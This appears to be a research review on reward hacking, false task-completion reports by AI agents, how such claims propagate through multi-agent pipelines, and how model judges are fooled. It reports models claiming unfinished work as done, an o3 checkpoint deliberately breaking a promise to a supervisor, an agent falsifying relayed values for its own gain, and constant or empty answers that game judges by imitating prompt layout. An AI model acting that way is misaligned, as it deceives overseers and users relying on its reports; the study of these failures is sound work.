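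Expected rewards are averages of this kind, weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead summarises the result as saying that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling, and calls this definition too restrictive. Under either description, practically no test suite or judge model is unhackable. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist, as with the three unmixed behaviours in the table.

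The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether training or search would find it. Later definitions cover what happens when someone optimises the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one from *Correlated Proxies*. That definition starts with a reference policy, such as the agent before training, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy did. By this standard, a gate can be imperfect and still safe to optimise if the agent ends up no worse than it started.

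*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), the standard experimental reference, showed that a language model can over-optimise a learned reward model. Beyond some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to predict does not. The more recent *OPD Before RL* is closer to completion reports, because the over-optimised feature was a statement in the response that it had met the criteria.

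### A bound, and the assumption behind it

If the verifier is nearly right, it seems that the gap between its reward and the true reward should be small. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, make this precise in a position paper on the environments that agents work in. Let V be the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier and V* the distribution of true outcomes. The bound rests on three assumptions:

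- The Kullback–Leibler divergence from V* to V, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is at most ε.
- The agent optimises its expected reward under V rather than under V*.
- The reward always lies between −C and C.

The expected reward under V then differs from the expected reward under V* by at most C√(2ε). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions when their divergence is small. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2, so a measured reward of 0.9 guarantees a true reward of at least 0.7. Halving the bound requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

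Everything depends on whether ε stays small after optimisation. We can test this on the retry loop, using a reward of 1 for finished work on the hard task and −1 for unfinished work, with V as the gate's verdicts.

| | Gate's verdict is "done" | Work is done | ε | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6.9% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Retries until acceptance | 100% | 29% | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.42 |

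The bound holds in both rows. But someone who measured ε on single attempts and then let the agent retry would expect a gap of at most 0.27 and get one of 1.42. The rewards can never differ by more than 2, so the correct bound of 1.57 is almost no reassurance. If the task is impossible and the gate ever accepts an attempt, ε is infinite.

Retries are also a mild form of optimisation, since the agent learns nothing from them. Training and search move an agent towards outputs that the verifier misjudges, and *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Ding and Wang recommend verifiers that adapt to the task, so that ε falls faster than the model overfits the proxy. In practice, the bound is useful only to someone who measures the verifier's errors on the optimised agent's output, which requires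 an independent way to check whether the work is done.

### Evidence that training inflates reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that its earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks that it had not. The card gives reinforcement learning as one possible source of this behaviour, because a model that tricks a fallible grader receives a high reward. It reports no experiment that isolates this cause in o3. OpenAI changed the incentive for the successor model, gpt-5-thinking, by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them.

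| Share of responses classified as deceptive | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These drops are large, but the two models differ in other ways besides this training, and the tests closely resemble the situations that the training covered. On AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. OpenAI later found two new deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and added tests for both in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

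Increasing the reward for honesty can also do harm. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models that learn through reinforcement learning to judge whether programs are correct or buggy, and varies the reward for an honest verdict of "buggy" relative to the reward for a bluff. It found almost no ratio at which honesty about buggy programs rose from the start without the model also beginning to call correct programs buggy. A gate that relied on such verdicts would exchange some false accepts for false rejects. When the honest verdict earned about twice the reward, just below the level where the study predicts damage, two models recognised correct programs about as often after 100 training steps as before (one went from 80% to 79%, the other from 74% to 78%), although one of the two dipped to 65% during training.

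Greenblatt describes a similar tendency in newer models from Anthropic, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". In his experience, the models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have skipped parts, typically those that are harder and not easy to check with a program. He suspects that the main cause is how graders score such tasks during training, since a model may score higher by leaving out a part that could visibly fail and not mentioning it. He attributes the behaviour more to habits and motivated reasoning than to a deliberate plan. When he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues questioned about a wrong "completed" tag repeated the claim every time. Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision,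 some of them in systems where a planning agent assigns work to others. His account is one of the few that draw on multi-agent systems, but it is one person's experience and cannot establish the cause.

The best evidence on the cause comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They used checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to do the task behaves the same as one that aims for a high score. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

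The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

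| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any added documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty suppressed the behaviour, and the documents did not create it. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out without telling the user. A second test is closer to a false completion report, because the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a report. It also produced a small difference early in training and a large one later.

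Later checkpoints might simply absorb the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, though unevenly across tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference for either changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular. The researchers also tested open models that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

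The experiment supports only the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. The o3 checkpoints it tested are not the model that OpenAI released, and no downstream agent read their reports. A fairly natural inference is that such a model would also adapt its completion reports to a gate in a pipeline if it treated the gate as a grader.

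### A shortcut that search did not find

An agent with an incentive to game a gate may not discover how. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested this in a system where an agent designs a machine-learning model and explains its choices, a verifier scores the explanation, and a search procedure uses the scores to guide the next design. For each claim in the explanation, the verifier makes a change that contradicts the claim and measures how much performance drops. If the agent states that a feature of the data is important, for example, the verifier removes the feature and retrains the model. The explanation's score is the average drop over all its claims.

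An agent can raise an average of this kind by leaving out claims that would fail. If only four of ten claims have any effect, deleting one of the other six raises the score by a factor of 10/9 without changing the design. The version of the verifier used in the experiments tests some claims together, which can reduce the gain from leaving claims out.

The researchers increased the weight of the explanation's score in steps until it far outweighed differences in accuracy. The number of claims did not decline significantly across six design tasks, and a different search method with roughly twice as many rounds gave the same result. The agent was able to take the shortcut of stating fewer claims, although it did not find it through search. When the prompt disclosed the scoring rule and told the agent to state fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks.

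Lee and colleagues call this result "largely structural". The search received scores but no count of claims, and it had at most 38 proposals in which to find a connection between the two. The statistical tests could detect only large trends, and all the runs used one model, Solar Pro 3. Reinforcement learning typically involves far more attempts, so the result is weak evidence about what long training would find. It is better evidence that a weakness in a gate does not always lead to false accepts after a few retries.

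The same study let the agent query the verifier up to four times per round before submitting its explanation, which is close to a retry with feedback from the gate. On four of the six tasks, the agent then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were within the normal variation between runs. On three tasks, the explanations scored only about a third to a half as well on data that the search had not used. On credit scoring, for example, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50% while the score on unseen data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from a rule limiting the scores of small designs, which applied only to the agents with access to the verifier.

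## How a false report passes from one agent to the next

A subagent working on the software project inference-sim added a field to a type of record and had to update every place where the code creates such a record. It reported "all construction sites updated" but had missed two, and records created there silently got a zero in the new field. According to *Agent Trust Boundaries*, the project's guide to working with agents, nobody had verified the claim.

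The subagent had edited the code, and its report was true except for the word "all", which the next stage depended on. A text search for the record's name would have found the two missed places, and the project now requires this search after any claim of this kind. In another case from the guide, a reviewing agent reported no critical or important issues in work that had 3 critical and 18 important ones, and the team lead accepted the totals without reading the review. These are one project's accounts of its own failures, so they show how a false report gets through but not how often.

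### What a handover leaves out

When a subagent condenses its work into a final message, it can easily leave out a caveat such as "I only searched the main folder" because the caveat isn't a result. The orchestrator may then shorten "the subagent reports that all sites are updated" to "all sites are updated" in its own summary. The next agent receives that sentence as background to its task, with no record to check it against and no sign that it began as one agent's claim.

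Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how much a subagent's summary loses. They built a store of files about fictional people and events, planted forged records in it and asked a question with two possible answers. The genuine record stayed in the store and, like every genuine record, had a line of provenance that the forgeries lacked. An agent failed a trial if it gave the forged answer to a question it answered correctly without the forgeries. The orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the subagent was either a second Opus 5 or the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

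| Who read the files | Forged answers in 180 trials |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 itself | 1 |
| An Opus 5 subagent, reporting to Opus 5 | 0 |
| A Haiku 4.5 subagent, reporting to Opus 5 | 75 |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 136 |

Delegation did no harm when the subagent was as capable as the orchestrator, but it did a lot of harm when a weaker subagent did the reading. The stronger orchestrator made up for only part of the difference.

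Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance every time it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 trials where the report left the warning out, compared with 21 of the 96 where the report included it. Even when included, the warning seemed to influence Opus 5 less than seeing the flaw directly. The link between omitted warnings and forged answers is only a correlation, and it did not appear with another kind of forgery, where just 55 reports included the warning but Opus 5 gave the forged answer only 20 times.

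Opus 5 also did less work of its own when it delegated, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool use compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that an agent can still check the work after receiving a subagent's report, but no longer has anything prompting it to do so.

A strong orchestrator was still vulnerable to some forgeries. One kind misled Opus 5 in 175 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, so delegation could hardly make the result worse. The false content was a fact in a file, not a claim that work was finished. A false claim such as "all sites updated" would probably be treated similarly, since it would reach the orchestrator in the same kind of report, but this is an inference.

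### The same text through two channels

In Claude Code, a subagent's report arrives as the result of a tool call, as file contents and test output do. Wang and Mannby tested whether this matters by giving models the same false report in two ways. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a subagent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer agent.

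The text was the same, so the difference must come from how it arrived. Models seem to treat a subagent's result more like an observation and a peer's message more like an opinion, although another model wrote both. This is close to what Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering. Models still adopted nearly half of the false peer messages.

Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 91% of trials after seeing a forged document, but in none after a peer's assertion without a document. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 25% and 58% of trials, respectively. Across 18 models, those more easily misled by documents tended to be harder to mislead by assertion. Wang and Mannby attribute roughly half of this contrast to content, because a document offers more than an assertion does. Still, a developer who tested Opus 5 only by having other agents argue with it would conclude that it is very hard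 to mislead, and would learn little about how it handles a subagent's report.

In its system card for Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quoted sentence does not specify how often this happens.

### Reviews with and without subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested how delegation affects claims of completion. They gave the five review tasks in OverclaimBench to six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model did each task 20 times when told to hand substantial parts to subagents and 20 times when told to do everything itself. The agents followed these instructions in all 1,200 runs.

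Delegation made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%. Agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Every model improved on all three measures.

The effect on honesty is harder to read. These counts follow from the rates published for each model.

| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
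|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 (43%) | 405 (68%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 66 (11%) | 12 (2%) |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 69 (12%) | 85 (14%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 207 (35%) | 98 (16%) |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

With delegation, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Assuming that reports of complete reviews never mention a gap, 52% of the reports that mentioned no gap were misleading without delegation, compared with 31% with it. A downstream agent can therefore trust such a report somewhat more when the review was delegated, but it will almost never be warned when files are missing.

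The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose with delegation, but this does not prove that delegation makes an orchestrator less candid. Delegation may have helped agents finish the reviews whose gaps they would have admitted, so that more of the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading ones. The increase was also concentrated in Anthropic's models, where the share rose from 65% to 88%. For OpenAI's models, it was already 95% without subagents and could not rise much further.

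The results do not show where a false claim began, because the researchers pooled what the orchestrator and its subagents had read. A subagent may have reported reading a whole folder when it had opened only half of it, or the orchestrator may have turned several honest partial reports into one claim of full coverage. These errors need different fixes, since a more careful orchestrator would help with the second but might not notice the first.

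Some orchestrators do report that they checked their subagents' work. In one run from the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 sent six subagents through all 221 files of a payments service and stated that it had re-verified every serious finding against the source. Re-verifying findings guards against false alarms, but it would not expose a subagent that skipped thirty files and reported nothing wrong in them, because there would be no finding to check.

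### Chains, orchestrators and shared workspaces

In a chain, each agent sees only what the previous one wrote. Wang and Mannby tested this by having an attacking agent try to mislead a worker, whose report then went to a final agent that saw neither the attack nor the source. The five models used as the final agent repeated the error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the worker had accepted it. When the researchers also gave them the source, these models made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still passing on false reports. This suggests that the final agents could judge the reports well enough but needed the source to check them against.

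A chain of agents can distort a report even when there is no attacker. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed technical product reports through three agents acting as an engineer, an advertising designer and a product manager. The 15 finished advertisements contained 61 deviations from the original reports: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. Advertising invites exaggeration, so a chain of coding agents may distort reports less. But a coding agent that shortens "works against the mock" to "works" also omits a limit and exaggerates a claim.

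Agents may also ask fewer questions when they work in a pipeline. In the same study, GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous travel or trading request directly, but none of the agents assessed in two-stage pipelines built on GPT-4o did so. The researchers ran each request only three times, and GPT-4o is an old model, but an agent that doesn't question an unclear request seems unlikely to question another agent's confident claim that a task is done.

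An orchestrator with several workers is better able to catch a false report than the last agent in a chain. It can compare the workers' reports, send one worker to inspect another's output, or open the files itself. The Haiku trials show that it may do little of this in practice. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure, because if it accepts a false claim, it can repeat that claim in its instructions to every later worker.

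In a shared workspace, agents read and write a common set of files. A false status note there could reach many readers and outlast the run that produced it, but any agent can compare the note with the work, which is stored beside it. None of the experiments above tests a workspace that several agents write to, so these points are inferences. Wang and Mannby's file store is partly similar, because the true record was always beside the false one. They also report that the attack did not carry over to a code repository, where checking a claim took a single search. A shared workspace probably helps to the extent that agents check the work as well as the note.

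### When the relaying agent gains from a false report

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues also simulated a relay in which one agent could benefit from misreporting. Two agents explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent a list of target cells and their true values to the first agent, which passed them on to the second. The second agent, which had no other source of information, chose a cell first, and the first agent then chose from those left.

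Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's total score first and their own score second. Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values (56%) that the first agent passed on were false. The rate in individual runs ranged from 37.5% to 75%.

In one round, the first agent reported a cell worth 2 points as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second agent took the cell with the inflated value, and the first took the one it had marked down. The team scored 3 points, the same as if the first agent had reported truthfully and the second had taken the better cell. The false report moved one point from the second agent to the first without lowering the team's score, so it did not conflict with the order of the goals. A coordinator that tracked only the team's score would have had no reason to suspect a false report.

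Not every false value fits this pattern. In a later round of the same run, the first agent reported a cell worth −1 as worth 1, which could have hurt the team if the second agent had chosen it. The 56% counts all wrong values, whatever the cause. All eight runs used the same goals, so they do not show how often the agent would have misreported without a score of its own. The nearest equivalent in a software pipeline would be a system that scores each agent separately and lets one agent describe the remaining work to another.

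### What three stages at 93% add up to

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each of which does its part correctly 93% of the time, and an error at any stage spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80

With ten such stages, the figure is 48%.

Agents in a pipeline may share a model or a misleading specification, so their errors are often not independent. Suppose that a shared cause makes all three stages fail together in 4% of tasks, and that the remaining errors are independent. If each stage is right in 93% of all tasks, it must be right in about 96.9% of the tasks without the shared failure. The pipeline then succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.969³, or about 0.87. Shared errors make the pipeline more reliable than the simple sum suggests, but they also make agreement between stages weaker evidence that the result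 is correct, because the stages can all be wrong for the same reason.

The calculation also changes if a stage checks earlier work for itself. After two independent stages, 13.5% of tasks contain an error. The third agent could then compare the work with the original request and the actual files, and correct any errors it finds before adding its own part.

| Three stages, each 93% reliable | Tasks finished correctly |
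|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checking | 80% |
| Shared cause in 4% of tasks, no checking | 87% |
| All errors shared, no checking | 93% |
| Independent errors, third stage corrects 20% of earlier ones | 83% |
| Independent errors, third stage corrects 80% of earlier ones | 90% |

A third agent that reads only its predecessor's summary is likely to be nearer 20% than 80%.

The 80% also measures how often the work is correct, not how often the agents report success. If every failing stage claims success, 20 tasks in 100 end in a false success. The number is lower if failing stages claim success only 36% of the time, the rate Advani found in tau2-bench, and the pipeline stops whenever a stage does not claim success. If each stage judges only its own part, all three stages then claim success on about 87 tasks in 100, of which 80 are correct and 7 are false successes. Honest reports of failure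 therefore remove about two-thirds of the false successes, even though the agents do the work no better.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults did more damage when they were hidden. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of three to seven arithmetic steps, with a fault introduced at the first. When a tool visibly failed, the agent did the calculation by hand and no later step went wrong. Three kinds of hidden fault, such as corrupted context, spoiled every later step. Across these and a fourth kind, an ambiguous instruction, the average number of later steps affected rose from 0.93 in the shortest chains to 4.67 in the longest. Retrying did not repair the hidden faults, because the agent reused the same bad information. Some of this growth is built into the design, since a wrong number fed into a correct calculation gives a wrong result, whereas in a software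 pipeline a later stage may not depend on the part that failed.

Even a simple prompt to check can stop an error at a handover. In a smaller set of trials in a real coding tool, Wang and Mannby found that a delegating orchestrator gave the forged answer in 15 of 40 trials. The count fell to 3 when a verifier required the subagent to quote the original record, to 1 when a verifier had been told only that the files might be unreliable, and to 0 when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. With 40 trials of each remedy, the differences between the three could be due to chance.

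## Model judges that decide whether work is done

Many kinds of work have no automated test, so developers often use a judge model to check them. The judge receives a prompt with the task, some record of the work and the criteria for success, and returns a verdict. It can act as a gate that approves or rejects one piece of work, either directly or by giving a score that must reach a threshold. It can also rank work by comparing two pieces and picking the better one.

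A win rate is the share of prompts on which a ranker prefers one model's answer to a rival's. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. An orchestrator could also use a ranker to choose among several agents' attempts at the same task. The winning attempt may still be unfinished, because the ranker picks a winner even when no agent has completed the task.

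What a judge can establish depends on what it sees.

| What the judge sees | What it can establish | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer or closing message | Whether the answer addresses the request | Everything the agent claims to have done |
| The answer and a reference answer | Whether the two agree | Whether the reference is right |
| The transcript | Which commands the agent ran and what they returned | The state of anything the agent did not inspect |
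| The environment, through tools of its own | Whether the required result exists | Anything the judge does not look at |

A model judge sees only the text in its prompt, not files, database records or live web pages. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when the decisive fact is missing from that text, the judge can only rely on its prior assumptions.

### Judges that read transcripts

Advani tested whether judges can spot a false success in a transcript. The test set contained 295 runs from tau2-bench, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, real successes and honest failures. Five models served as judges. Each stated whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to have failed. Each judge worked under five conditions:

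- It read the full transcript.
- It read the transcript without the agent's closing message.
- It read the full transcript and a checklist of five things to verify, such as whether any tool had returned an error.
- It read only the customer's requests and the record of tool use, with the agent's own messages removed.
- It read the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

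Three of the judges also had a sixth trial, in which the prompt included the benchmark's specification of the task and the actions it required. The agents never had this information.

The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

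| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tool record only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
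| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65. Even the best judge was more suspicious of the agent that had done the work in about 36% of pairs.

Confident wording contributed to the judges' errors. Advani measured this effect in three judges, whose average failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when a transcript contained claims of completion than when it contained admissions of failure. When Advani compared pairs of false successes and honest failures, the judge gave the higher failure score to the honest agent in 70% to 82% of pairs, although neither agent had done the work. An admission of failure is good evidence of a run's outcome, unlike a confident claim of success.

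Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still did poorly after Advani removed the agent's messages. With only the tool record, their AUROC ranged from 0.479 to 0.605. They seem to have had trouble telling from the record whether the right changes had happened, even with a list of the expected actions in the prompt.

Advani's second test used 200 failed AppWorld runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. Three judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, sometimes with the task or a hint added. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.537, when reminded that reading data cannot complete a task that requires changing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0.274 with the same reminder.

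The AppWorld result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures whether a judge's scores separate failed agents that claimed success from failed agents that did not. That is a different skill from recognising finished work. The judge was asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was no in all 200 runs. A perfect judge would have answered no every time with full confidence, so its AUROC would have been exactly 0.5.

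Both tests used single agents, but a judge between two agents would probably make similar errors, at least if it were from the same generation of models.

### A word counter that did better

Advani also trained small text classifiers to separate false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. The main one counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to rare ones, and combines them through a few hundred decision trees. On tasks not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge model takes about four seconds.

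Advani compared the classifier with the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, in a scenario where a human reviewer can check only a fixed share of runs and starts with the most suspicious.

| Share of runs reviewed | False successes found by classifier | Classifier's flags that were right | False successes found by judge | Judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
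| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

These figures cannot come from the same mix of runs. If the classifier flags 10% of runs, and half of those flags are right and cover 72% of all false successes, then about 7% of the runs were false successes. The same calculation for the judge gives about 45%. At that rate, a reviewer who looks at 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% is better than it looks. The 58% of its flags that were right is inflated because false successes were so common. The classifier still does better after adjusting for this difference. In a set with 7% false successes, the judge would find roughly 16% of them at a 10% review rate, and only about one flag in nine would be right.

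In 1,000 runs of that kind, the classifier would flag 100, of which 50 would be false successes. It would miss about 20 other false successes. The classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but as an automatic gate it would reject about as much good work as bad.

The classifier's most important phrases included "has been" and "successfully", though none mattered much individually. The classifier might partly have learned to recognise Advani's labelling rule, because a run had to contain a phrase of this kind to count as a false success, but not to count as a real one. Two checks suggest that the rule isn't the main explanation for the classifier's performance. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC on randomly chosen test runs only from 0.940 to 0.939. A version trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well as one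 trained on the closing message alone, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.934.

The classifier generalized well to models it had not seen, but poorly to new subject matter. Training on airline runs and testing on retail runs, or the reverse, gave a best AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC of a simpler linear classifier to 0.83 but made the decision-tree version worse. Someone setting up a new pipeline would therefore need a reliable way to check whether work was done, for at least a few hundred runs, before the classifier could help.

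It is also unclear how long such a classifier would keep working if agents were trained against it. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, and the classifier flagged only 10 of them. This suggests it can miss false claims in unfamiliar wording, but no agent in the test had any incentive to avoid detection.

Closer evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which describes running self-improving agents on contract review, compliance and code assessment. In one case, an optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score from a judge, and the new instructions made the agent surround its explanations with words that the judge scored highly. The judge then approved 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the agent became no better at finding defects. Training could probably find the words that a simple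 classifier penalises in much the same way. Developers could reduce this risk by using the classifier only to pick runs for human review and keeping its scores out of training and selection.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Comparing an answer with a correct reference should be much easier than judging a transcript. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on this easier task. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. The researchers tested ten responses that contained no answer, some only one character long, on questions from five collections of mathematics and general reasoning problems.

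The table shows the share of these empty responses that each judge accepted. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary responses. A kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Worst case | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
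| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Repaired judge, 32 billion parameters | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Repaired judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans nearly as closely as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. A developer who validated it on ordinary answers would have had no reason to suspect this, because those are rarely empty.

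Training a model on a judge's rewards can make it often produce empty responses that the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues discovered this weakness when they used Qwen2.5-72B to reward another model during reinforcement learning. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and became stock opening phrases with no reasoning or answer after them. The judge kept rewarding them, so by then its approval was almost no evidence that the model had answered the question.

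To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 existing examples and trained two new judges on the combined set. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not in the training data, and agreed with humans about as well as before. However, ten fixed responses are an easier test than a model that keeps searching for new ones.

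Other remedies were less dependable. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-accept rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared two answers, nearly eliminated the larger model's errors on mathematics, but reduced its error rate on one of the general reasoning collections only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

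None of these tests involved a pipeline. Reports between agents usually contain more than a stock phrase, so the rates would not apply directly. The training collapse is the more relevant finding for developers who use a judge's scores to train or select their agents.

### A constant answer at the top of the rankings

In 2024, developers commonly compared new models on benchmarks scored by model judges because they were quick and cheap. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), scoring a model on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts, cost about $25, and the results agreed 89.1% of the time with a ranking based on human votes.

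*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic benchmarks with a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same uninformative text for every prompt.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result from a real model, as verified by the benchmark | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
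| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The successful answer won by imitating the layout of the judge's prompt, which led the judge to mistake the submission for part of that prompt. Constant texts that only claimed to be accurate and complete had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Advani's judges were much more susceptible to confident language, perhaps because they had no competing answer to compare it with.

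Two simple defences failed in the same study: keeping the judge's prompt secret, and filtering out text to which a language model assigned a low probability. AlpacaEval 2.0 already adjusted for length, which helped the constant answer because it was short. LMArena later added style control to Arena-Hard-Auto, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. Style control addresses a judge's bias towards long, well-formatted answers, but not errors in identifying where the answer begins and ends.

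The judge in the main experiment was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so the scores don't show how current judges would respond. But a judge in a pipeline still reads its own instructions and the agent's work as one stretch of text, and an upstream agent controls part of that text.

### Six rounds of better instructions

Wahi tried to reduce a model judge's mistakes by revising its instructions. The judge rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and after each revision Wahi counted how often its rating exactly matched a reference rating.

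| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 |
| 3 | Upper limits on scores for one kind of memory leak | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 |
| 5 | Upper limits on scores for another kind of leak | 23 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 |

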